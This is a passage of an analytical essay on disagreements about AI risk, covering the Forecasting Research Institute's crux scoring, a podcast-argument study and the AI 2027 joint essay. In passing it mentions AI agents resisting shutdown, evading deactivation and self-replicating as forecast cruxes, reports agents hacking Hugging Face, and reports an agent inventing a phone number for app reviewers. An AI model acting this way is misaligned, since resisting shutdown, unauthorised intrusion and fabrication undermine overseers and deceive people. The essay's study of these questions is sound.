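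The match was not perfect. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's EA Forum announcement noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the first point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission is serious because this claim reverses the skeptics' favourite argument.

FRI also judged the summaries itself and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, although some volunteered that it hadn't. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not. People can also repeat an argument accurately without grasping why others find it convincing, and a survey can't detect that. But if understanding were the main obstacle, 80 hours of reading and discussion should have changed the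 median skeptic's estimate by more than 0.02 percentage points.

### Scoring a crux

To find out whether different expectations about the next few years explained the dispute, FRI ranked cruxes by their value of information. This score measures how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. A question scores well if both answers are reasonably likely and would lead to very different forecasts.

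Let *p* be someone's current probability of catastrophe and *c* their probability that the crux event happens. Let *q*₁ be the probability they would give catastrophe if the event happened, and *q*₀ the probability they would give if it did not. FRI asked participants for *p*, *c* and *q*₁, and worked out *q*₀ from the rule that the two later forecasts must average out to the present one:

*p* = *c* *q*₁ + (1 − *c*) *q*₀

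The following calculation reproduces the example scores that Rosenberg and colleagues give:

value of information = *c* × D(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*q*₀, *p*)

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), with logarithms to base 10. D is a standard measure of the distance between two probability forecasts, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast does not change and grows as the change gets larger.

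The invented figures for Ana and Ben in the double crux discussion show how this works. For Ana, *p* is 30%, *c* (the chance that by 2030 AI agents will seriously resist being shut down) is 50%, *q*₁ is 50% and *q*₀ is 10%.

- If the agents resist: D = 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) = 0.038
- If they don't: D = 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) = 0.051
- Value of information: the average of the two, about 0.044

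For Ben, the same four figures are about 1%, 5%, 11% and 0.5%, and his score is 0.0043, a tenth of Ana's. That seems to undervalue the question, because his forecast would rise more than tenfold if the agents resisted. His score is low because he is already nearly certain there will be no catastrophe and so has little left to learn.

FRI therefore also divided each score by the person's maximum possible score, which is the score for a question whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The maximum is 0.265 for Ana and 0.025 for Ben. The shutdown question scores about 17% of the maximum for each of them.

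### What the real cruxes were worth

None of the 2030 questions came close to 17% for the typical member of either group. The table gives the median probability for six of them and their median value as a share of the crystal ball's value.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: probability | Skeptics: probability | Concerned: value | Skeptics: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
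| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |

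The results were higher when each participant's best question was picked from the list. That question was worth 5.3% of the crystal ball for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. But the best question differed from person to person, and picking the best of more than thirty rough forecasts will exaggerate the value of the one picked.

For each group, the most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw such a change as indirect evidence than that they were conforming. If someone whose judgment you trust has become much more worried by 2030, something alarming has probably happened. By the same reasoning, the groups had little trust in each other's judgment, since the median skeptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers changed their minds.

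The two sides also disagreed sharply about some near-term events that had little bearing on the main dispute. One side gave an 80% probability to compulsory testing in the United States and the other gave 10%, but the median participant on each side would not have changed their estimate of the risk whether or not it happened. The same was true of faster American economic growth, which people often treat as an important sign. Some participants saw no connection between growth and AI risk, and some thought that 4% annual growth would not be very surprising even without AI.

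The mathematics question was also nearly useless as a crux, although it described one of the most dramatic achievements on FRI's list. The skeptics thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group did, but the median skeptic did not expect to learn anything from it. The concerned group's median forecast was slightly lower if it happened (20%) than if it did not (about 24%).

Arithmetic partly explains weak cruxes. A skeptic at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, by the same rule that limited how likely Beckstead was to raise his 15%. Several events together might still change a forecast a lot. FRI didn't ask for forecasts that assumed more than one event, so it could not say how someone would respond if three alarming things all happened by 2030.

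### Closing 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap

Two people can both learn from the answer to a question without moving closer to agreement, so FRI used another score, value of discrimination, to measure how much an answer would be expected to narrow the gap between two forecasts. It calculated this for all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The question about evaluators finding dangerous abilities did best, with the largest expected reduction in disagreement for 49 of the pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

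The pair in the middle of the ranking were a skeptic and a concerned participant, whom FRI gave the aliases Blake and Yael. Their forecasts show where the expected agreement comes from.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
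| Probability that evaluators find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

If the evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly reacts. If they find nothing, it shrinks. FRI combined the pair's probabilities for the finding into a single estimate of 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that estimate gives an average of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. FRI reports a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35% of the gap, apparently because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

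Even this small gain depends on an assumption that Yael would reject. With Yael's own 31.5% probability that evaluators will find something by 2030, the average later gap is 22.7 points, the same as today, because someone with consistent forecasts cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction. With Blake's 15%, the average falls to 20.9. The two are expected to agree more only if Yael's probability is too high. Most of the expected convergence would therefore come from the concerned side becoming less worried when 2030 arrives and evaluators have found nothing.

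Other questions were expected to push people apart. The one expected to do so most was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. A concerned participant with the alias Riley would lower their estimate of the risk from 30% to 15% if the researchers did, and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Riley thought the second outcome was four times as likely. A skeptic called Claire, who put the risk at one in a billion, would not change that estimate in either case, so the two would probably end up further apart.

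### The leading crux and its status in late 2026

The question about evaluators is whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project will conclude by 31 December 2030 that the best AI models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

This wording is demanding because it requires an evaluation group to reach a stated conclusion about all three abilities. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong complained that one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the others for frontier models built to run on specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. The wording is also permissive, because the models don't have to use the abilities outside a test or harm anyone. A skeptic with the alias James objected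 that models might pass only barely, and that people would respond to such a finding by improving their safeguards.

By late 2026 there was also evidence from outside the evaluators' tests. OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, which makes the finding easier to imagine than it was in 2023. But the hack doesn't amount to the finding, because agents can break into a company's systems without being able to copy themselves, pay for their own computing or survive a determined attempt to switch them off. The question is best treated as open until the end of 2030 unless an evaluator reports the finding sooner.

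The hacking may be more relevant to another question on FRI's list, which is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour. Autonomous hacking by the system counts as such behaviour, but a positive answer also requires the developer to have tried to disable or destroy that system. The median concerned participant gave this a 30% chance by 2030 and the median skeptic 5%.

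By their own estimates, the skeptics' median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators announced the finding, while the concerned group's would stay at 25%. The concerned group's median would then be 25 times the skeptics' instead of 250 times, but the gap in percentage points would barely change. Some concerned participants said the finding would reassure them because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time, while others would be more worried because the danger would have arrived sooner.

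FRI published the forecasts under aliases, so outsiders can't check whether participants have updated as they said they would. FRI would have to survey the same people again. The stated updates may also be unreliable. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would not affect their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts within weeks because policymakers and the public were paying attention to AI.

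Their answers also depended on how long they thought. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question, their median probability of existential catastrophe if both disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour, it was 17%, which was below their starting forecast. They may have decided that such disasters would frighten governments into action. Individual answers in the hour-long forecasts ranged from 6% to 90%, so even an obvious warning would probably not have a clear effect on the group.

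### A narrower gap over a thousand years

Expectations about the more distant future explain more of the dispute. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because of misuse or misalignment, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median probability that at least one of these would happen in each period.

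| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of something very bad and the skeptics gave 30%. (The skeptics' column adds to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.) The concerned group expected the danger soon, while the skeptics spread it over centuries.

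Much of the narrowing between the two groups' forecasts comes from changing the outcome, so it doesn't show that the dispute is mainly about timing. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years reduces the ratio further, to 1.3. For one of the milder outcomes, a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI, the skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%.

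Both sides expected very capable AI to arrive this century. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed sharply about what would follow. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, and three of the eleven skeptics said it would never happen.

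The skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest to automate, as developers of self-driving cars had found. Machines would need physical skills as well as intelligence, and progress in robotics might be slow. People might also decide not to use the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

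The groups were similarly split over economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics was 11%, lower than any in the concerned group. Yet a growth boom would not settle the argument. Across both groups, ten people said it would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought rapid growth would prove that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

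### How much to trust a long argument

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The skeptics generally started from the observation that the world changes slowly and that predictions of sudden transformation are usually wrong, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when more intelligent humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than they are.

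Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future. This accurately describes how the two sides talked, but it makes the skeptics sound less theoretical than they were. Many of them made a multi-step argument themselves, that a catastrophe requires a long series of uncertain events and so the combined probability must be small. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi pointed out that the same kind of argument can be made in the other direction, by listing everything that has to go right for humanity to survive.

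Suppose, using invented numbers, that five independent steps each have a 60% chance of happening. The chance that all five happen is about 8%. The risk of catastrophe is therefore about 8% if all five are needed for catastrophe, but about 92% if all five are needed for survival. The arithmetic doesn't determine which list to write, and people will choose according to what they already regard as the normal outcome. Lifland and Soares had made nearly the same objection to the six steps in Carlsmith's report.

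One reader of FRI's announcement said that the concerned group's trust in long arguments was a difference in worldview only if they also relied on such arguments for other subjects. If they did so only for AI, the reader said, it might be special pleading. Another reader thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while someone who expects a break with it has to explain why.

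This second explanation seems right, so the style of the concerned group's case is only weak evidence of a flaw in their thinking. But the explanation doesn't make their conclusion any more probable. Someone who has to depart from precedent to make a case still has to overcome the poor record of people who did so before.

### Readings that favour each side

One reader accepted that explanation but still counted the result in the skeptics' favor. The reader wrote that if a complicated argument fails to sway intelligent people with a good forecasting record, it is probably not strong enough to outweigh the general rule that such arguments are wrong. The reader also thought the concerned side had more reason to deceive itself, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1%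 to 2% or 3%. The reader would have drawn a different conclusion if all the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1% or 2%.

This is less convincing because the skeptics' arguments did not move the concerned group much either, and several members of that group also had strong public records of short-term forecasting. Such records are also weaker evidence here, since the average question in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters was open for 214 days. On AI in particular, the superforecasters in the earlier tournament had underestimated progress even more than the experts had.

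A reader who sympathises with the concerned side can point to a tension in the skeptics' forecasts. They thought it 90% likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, yet put the chance of existential catastrophe by then at about one in 800. To hold both views, they had to be very confident that people would keep such systems under control, that the systems wouldn't want to harm people, or that killing nearly everyone would remain too hard. They had arguments for each, but none is so well tested that it obviously supports an estimate that low, and a small chance that all of them are wrong would raise the total risk a great deal.

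The skeptics could reply that the definition of existential catastrophe was extreme and that they were much less confident about milder disasters. Several objected to the name "skeptic" because they considered even a 1% risk high. One said that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. If that view was common, the groups disagreed less about policy than about probabilities, as answers to the tournament's spending questions had also suggested.

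Twenty-two people are too few to show how common any of these views is. The medians come from groups of eleven, sometimes fewer, and most of the cruxes are too close together to rank with confidence. Views also varied widely within each group. Initial forecasts on the concerned side ran from 4% to 65%, while the highest among the skeptics was 3%, three times the skeptics' entry limit for the tournament. Some of the concerned participants came through the funder, and FRI chose people on both sides for being pleasant to argue with. More hostile or less patient people might have revealed other disagreements.

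### A similar map from podcast transcripts

In December 2025, Koçak and colleagues first posted a study that looked for the sources of the dispute without recruiting participants. They used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series in which AI often comes up. The figures here come from a September 2026 revision, which covers episodes up to March 2026.

Two language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and broke it down into conclusions and premises. A third model compared their answers and produced the final version. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values, and added premises that a speaker seemed to assume without stating. They then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for where the two conflicted.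 The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

In one pair, Yann LeCun argues that people can manage the dangers of AI through gradual development and countermeasures, and Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how gradually AI will improve, whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that leaves no chance to try again.

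In the study, a conflict is a "root" if it would remain after the others were resolved. The table compares how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments about existential risk with how often it was a root of disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
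| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Koçak and colleagues conclude that the dispute is mostly about what will happen and why, and that their method gives a bystander much of the map of the disagreement that FRI's collaboration "painstakingly constructs". The findings do overlap, since the podcast guests, like FRI's participants, disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, whether it would develop harmful goals and whether people could keep control.

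The two studies support each other less on values than this suggests. None of FRI's four explanations singled out moral values, so its participants' silence about them is not strong evidence. Podcast guests also leave many of their values unstated. The models looked for these too, and labelled more than 40% of the value premises they found as implicit, but they may have missed assumptions that the speaker and the host shared. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check whether the models had correctly identified the disagreements between arguments.

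The podcast method also has no obvious way to capture one of FRI's main findings, that people differ in how much they trust long theoretical arguments. Two speakers can accept every premise of an argument and still disagree about how much confidence its conclusion deserves. Interviews don't usually reveal how likely the guests think each step is, or what evidence would change their minds. FRI's participants had to give those numbers, which showed that both sides expected powerful AI this century and that a famous mathematical proof would hardly matter to either. For a reader who only wants to know what the argument is about, the transcripts are a much less time-consuming source than a project that took some 1,200 hours of participants' time.

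## The joint essay by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In November 2025, five public opponents wrote and signed a joint essay on what they agreed about. Three had worked on AI 2027, and the other two had written its best-known rival, *AI as Normal Technology*. In FRI's 2023 project, by contrast, the forecasters argued under aliases, and FRI's staff wrote up what divided them.

### Two forecasts from April 2025

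The AI 2027 team expects AI to transform the world within about ten years. The decisive step in its forecast is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better ones. The team thinks the resulting systems would be capable enough to overcome the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies, for example by getting bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute, coincidentally two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its largest effects will take decades. They also argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

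Steve Newman, who writes about AI progress, explains Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning in *Lab vs. Life*. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations adapt their procedures and rules. Each step depends on the one before, but the early steps also need lessons from the later ones. AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's driverless cars took about twenty years to develop because engineers had to test each version on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess.

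The two sides disagree even about how AI is used today. In mid-2025 Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of the AI 2027 team in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) pointed to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

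### How opponents came to write together

Kokotajlo had debated both Narayanan and Kapoor in public, and Lifland had debated Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations within a year and found them much more useful than written rebuttals. They complained that Alexander mostly talked past them in his reply. He treated recursive self-improvement as a crux and was surprised that they barely mentioned it. They had mostly left it out because they thought the real bottlenecks were outside the AI system, where a better design couldn't remove them.

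In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had also made similar short-term forecasts.

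Carlini wrote a first draft from these and other conversations, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. *Asterisk* magazine published it on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The essay has eleven numbered points, and under many of them the two sides explain how their reasons or expectations differ.

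### The eleven points

Much of the essay depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply. Five of the essay's points are forecasts.

| Shared forecast | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology that spreads fairly gradually. | The AI 2027 team thinks this may stop being true somewhat before strong AGI arrives. |
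| Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if people built and deployed it within ten years. | The AI 2027 team thinks this more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it. |
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly on all the leading ones by 2027 or 2028. | Narayanan and Kapoor still expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. |
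| AI may still fail at chores such as booking a flight at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before that year. | The AI 2027 team expects developers to fix such failures within about ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet. | The AI 2027 team expects something far more important to follow quickly. |

The AI 2027 team "only barely" accepted the date in the fourth row. Its three signatories gave median dates for strong AGI ranging from 2030 to 2035.

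The other six points concern policy. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values, so every AI system should be treated as possibly misaligned. Current systems should not control data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. Developers should disclose their safety measures, allow independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and governments should hire people who understand the technology. The five also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which they thought could be catastrophic.

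### A crux that is hard to test

The first two forecasts come close to a double crux. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology as long as strong AGI is absent, and that it won't be if strong AGI arrives within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view would have failed in the second case. The five writers succeeded by Sabien's standard, which requires only shared if-then statements, even though none of them changed their mind about the future.

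But the second statement is almost true by definition, because a system that adapts as well as the best people could move to new work as fast as they do. The two sides also picture the arrival of strong AGI differently. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so they think nobody could produce it in a laboratory by making language models larger. The AI 2027 team thinks AI companies are already on the way to building it.

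Under the first forecast, automating part of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically, because the rest becomes the bottleneck. If AI does 70% of the work instantly and people do the other 30% at their old pace, research goes about 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3). At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 100% people no longer limit it. The sides disagree about whether the human share will shrink to nothing or researchers will keep running into new work that AI can't do, and the two futures look alike while that share is still 30%.

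Near-term events may therefore be poor evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one side gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and the other gives it 2%. Its arrival would favour the first side by 20 to 1, but if it didn't arrive, that would favour the second side by only 98 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1.

In *When AI Builds AI*, the report on the CSET workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) doubt that even better data would settle the matter in advance. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress will see a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress will blame the software tools. If AI automates more tasks, the person who expects slow progress can say that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

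### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on the future

Two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a middle ground between the two worldviews is hard to find because each rests on a different account of how technology changes society, so combining parts of both may lead to contradictions. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong "wholesale". But in the same piece, they announced that they were working on a joint statement with the AI 2027 team.

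Two theories can make the same predictions for the next three years even if there is no sensible way to average them, and the joint essay didn't try to. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that common ground on policy mattered more than common beliefs.

People with different forecasts can still agree on a policy if it would be worthwhile whichever forecast is right. Outside audits would catch ordinary failures if AI develops slowly and might catch much worse ones if it doesn't. People disagree when a policy would help in one case and do harm in the other. Suppose a strict limit on AI development would prevent 100 units of harm if an intelligence explosion were coming and cause 10 units if it weren't. If *p* is the probability of an explosion, the limit is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 1/11, about 9%. Someone who puts *p* at 30% should support the limit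 and someone who puts it at 2% should oppose it, even if they agree on every other number.

The two sides do disagree over policies of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, or trying to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it would concentrate the market and leave society less able to absorb shocks. AI Futures Project replied that most serious proposals would restrict the large companies or commit countries to slow down together, which might reduce both dangers. It called the other side "75% allies", but wanted any trade-off to allow for the possibility that AI is the greatest challenge humanity has faced.

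The two sides support some of the same policies for different purposes. Both want alignment research and other means of controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think control without alignment is achievable and not especially hard. The AI 2027 team expects control to fail once AI is much more capable than people, and in its reply compared relying on control to using ordinary web encryption against the Mossad. The two sides could therefore agree to fund both alignment and control but disagree about which to cut first.

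### Were the points too easy?

One objection to the joint essay is that it required few concessions from the signatories. Several of its forecasts are only that something is possible, or that nobody would be very surprised by it. Two people could both sign such a forecast even if one gives AI a 20% chance of beating the leading benchmarks by 2028 and the other gives it 95%. The policy agreement also wasn't new, since Alexander had already listed transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation in his reply as things both sides wanted.

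The first forecast, though, was a real concession. Alexander had argued that AI was already "profoundly abnormal" and appeared to be spreading faster than any earlier technology. A few months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed a statement that AI would be normal, and would spread fairly gradually, until strong AGI. Alexander didn't sign it, so the contrast may reflect a difference within the team as much as a change of mind. Points that are easy to agree on can also be useful to people outside the argument. One reader thanked the five for making it harder to claim that experts' disagreement is a reason to abandon caution.

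Another reader asked what each side could observe in the next two or three years that would most change its view. The joint essay doesn't answer this, which is a more serious weakness than how easy its points are. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* gave a partial answer for Narayanan, reporting that he had said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26.

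Another fair objection is that five willing authors don't represent two camps. Nobody as unworried as Yann LeCun or as worried as Yudkowsky took part. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "AI skeptics" and say their expectations for AI's effect on jobs are more aggressive than those of most economists who study it. The five had also learned to get along, which may be why they could write together.

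The CSET workshop partly answers this objection. It included people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, who differed widely on how likely an intelligence explosion was. Toner and colleagues report broad agreement that one was possible and that governments should prepare now. But the participants had all accepted an invitation to discuss automating AI research, so people who find the subject silly were probably missing there too.

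### How the forecasts have fared

The benchmark forecast looks accurate so far. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI had begun to saturate most major benchmarks by April 2026.

The joint essay's description of AI before strong AGI has proved less accurate. It described AI as mostly a tool that wouldn't be able to work autonomously for long periods. Two months later, the software company Cursor ran hundreds of AI agents continuously for a week to build a web browser. The browser could display simple sites but was far from finished. In February 2026, Carlini himself had Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face later that year also kept going for days.

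The five also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI already solves open research problems in mathematics, so in that field the forecast has failed more than two years early. As in FRI's tournament, both sides had underestimated AI. The joint essay made no exception for mathematics, though a defender could argue that the field is a special case because a computer can check a proof.

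The forecast about everyday chores is still open. In Kapoor and colleagues' first experiment, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. A person had to step in when the agent lost track of its login details, and it made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The whole task cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. The agent did not yet work out of the box, since setting it up took roughly eight hours of people's time.

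### The promised tests

At the end of the joint essay, its authors said they were working together on measurements that could show which future was coming. The closest project to appear so far is CRUX, which ran the App Store experiment and gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks. Its launch paper cites the joint essay and has 17 authors with a range of expectations about AI. They include Kapoor, Narayanan, Newman and Helen Toner, but nobody from the AI 2027 team.

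That absence weakens CRUX as a way to settle this dispute. In a later test, expert reviewers firmly rejected AI research papers written by leading agents. Narayanan and Kapoor can take this as support, but the AI 2027 team never agreed in advance that the test was fair. The result also fits the AI 2027 team members' own median dates for strong AGI. No measurement designed by both sides seems to have appeared by December 2026.

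There is little sign that the joint essay has affected policy. Larsen co-wrote *When AI Builds AI*, which adapts two charts from Kapoor and recommends more transparency about automated AI research, but it reports on a workshop held four months before the joint essay was published. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes 23 "low-regret" policies, the kind that people with different forecasts might all accept. It starts from a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor the AI 2027 team appears to have published policy work that builds on the eleven points.

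### The normal technology view in November 2026

A year after the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, another member of CRUX, as they launched a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by whether people take AI's power seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. They argue that many AI company leaders take only AI's power seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. People who want to protect existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Those in the "missing" quadrant take both seriously. For example, they accept that clinical trials will hold back AI-designed drugs and look for ways to make the trials faster.

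Narayanan and Kapoor still expect people and organisations to set the pace, which has been their central claim since April 2025. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In September 2025 they explained why they hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, but it is now the first question on their research agenda.

The joint essay does not deserve credit for this. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in September 2025 that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened, and Kapoor had spent two days on the subject at CSET before that. Since then, AI agents have become much more capable, and the employees who signed the July letter believe their companies are close to fully automating AI research. Anyone studying the future of AI in late 2026 would have had reason to prioritize the question.

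## What studies of assigned dissent, rival scientists and public audiences show

Most of the AI projects had few participants and no comparison group. Psychologists and management researchers have tested similar methods for decades under better conditions, often on problems with a known answer. Some of their findings apply to AI risk communities, but the settings differ in important ways.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

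A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587 to collect everything bad about candidates for sainthood, and abolished it in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), believes that a real opponent helps a group more than someone acting the part.

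In the first of Nemeth's two experiments on assigned dissent, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed an injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and Nemeth knew from earlier tests that everyone would favour a low figure. Participants thought they were reading one another's messages, but the researchers had written all of them in advance. In some groups, one member seemed to argue for a high figure. This dissenter's arguments were always the same, but the researchers presented the dissenter to some participants as sincere and to others as someone they had asked to play devil's advocate.

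Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more reasons for the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that she disagreed, or didn't know what she thought. An accomplice typed the same comments in every condition while the group discussed a management problem, and participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Participants who heard the sincere dissenter suggested more and better solutions. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, including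 the one known to agree with the assigned position. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a role, because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether answers were correct. Someone could list more considerations on both sides of the AI question without giving a more accurate probability. Spirituality & Health also reports only the direction of the differences, not their size.

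Older research on decision-making is more favourable to devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past studies also supported dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan. Both techniques worked better than relying on unchallenged expert advice.

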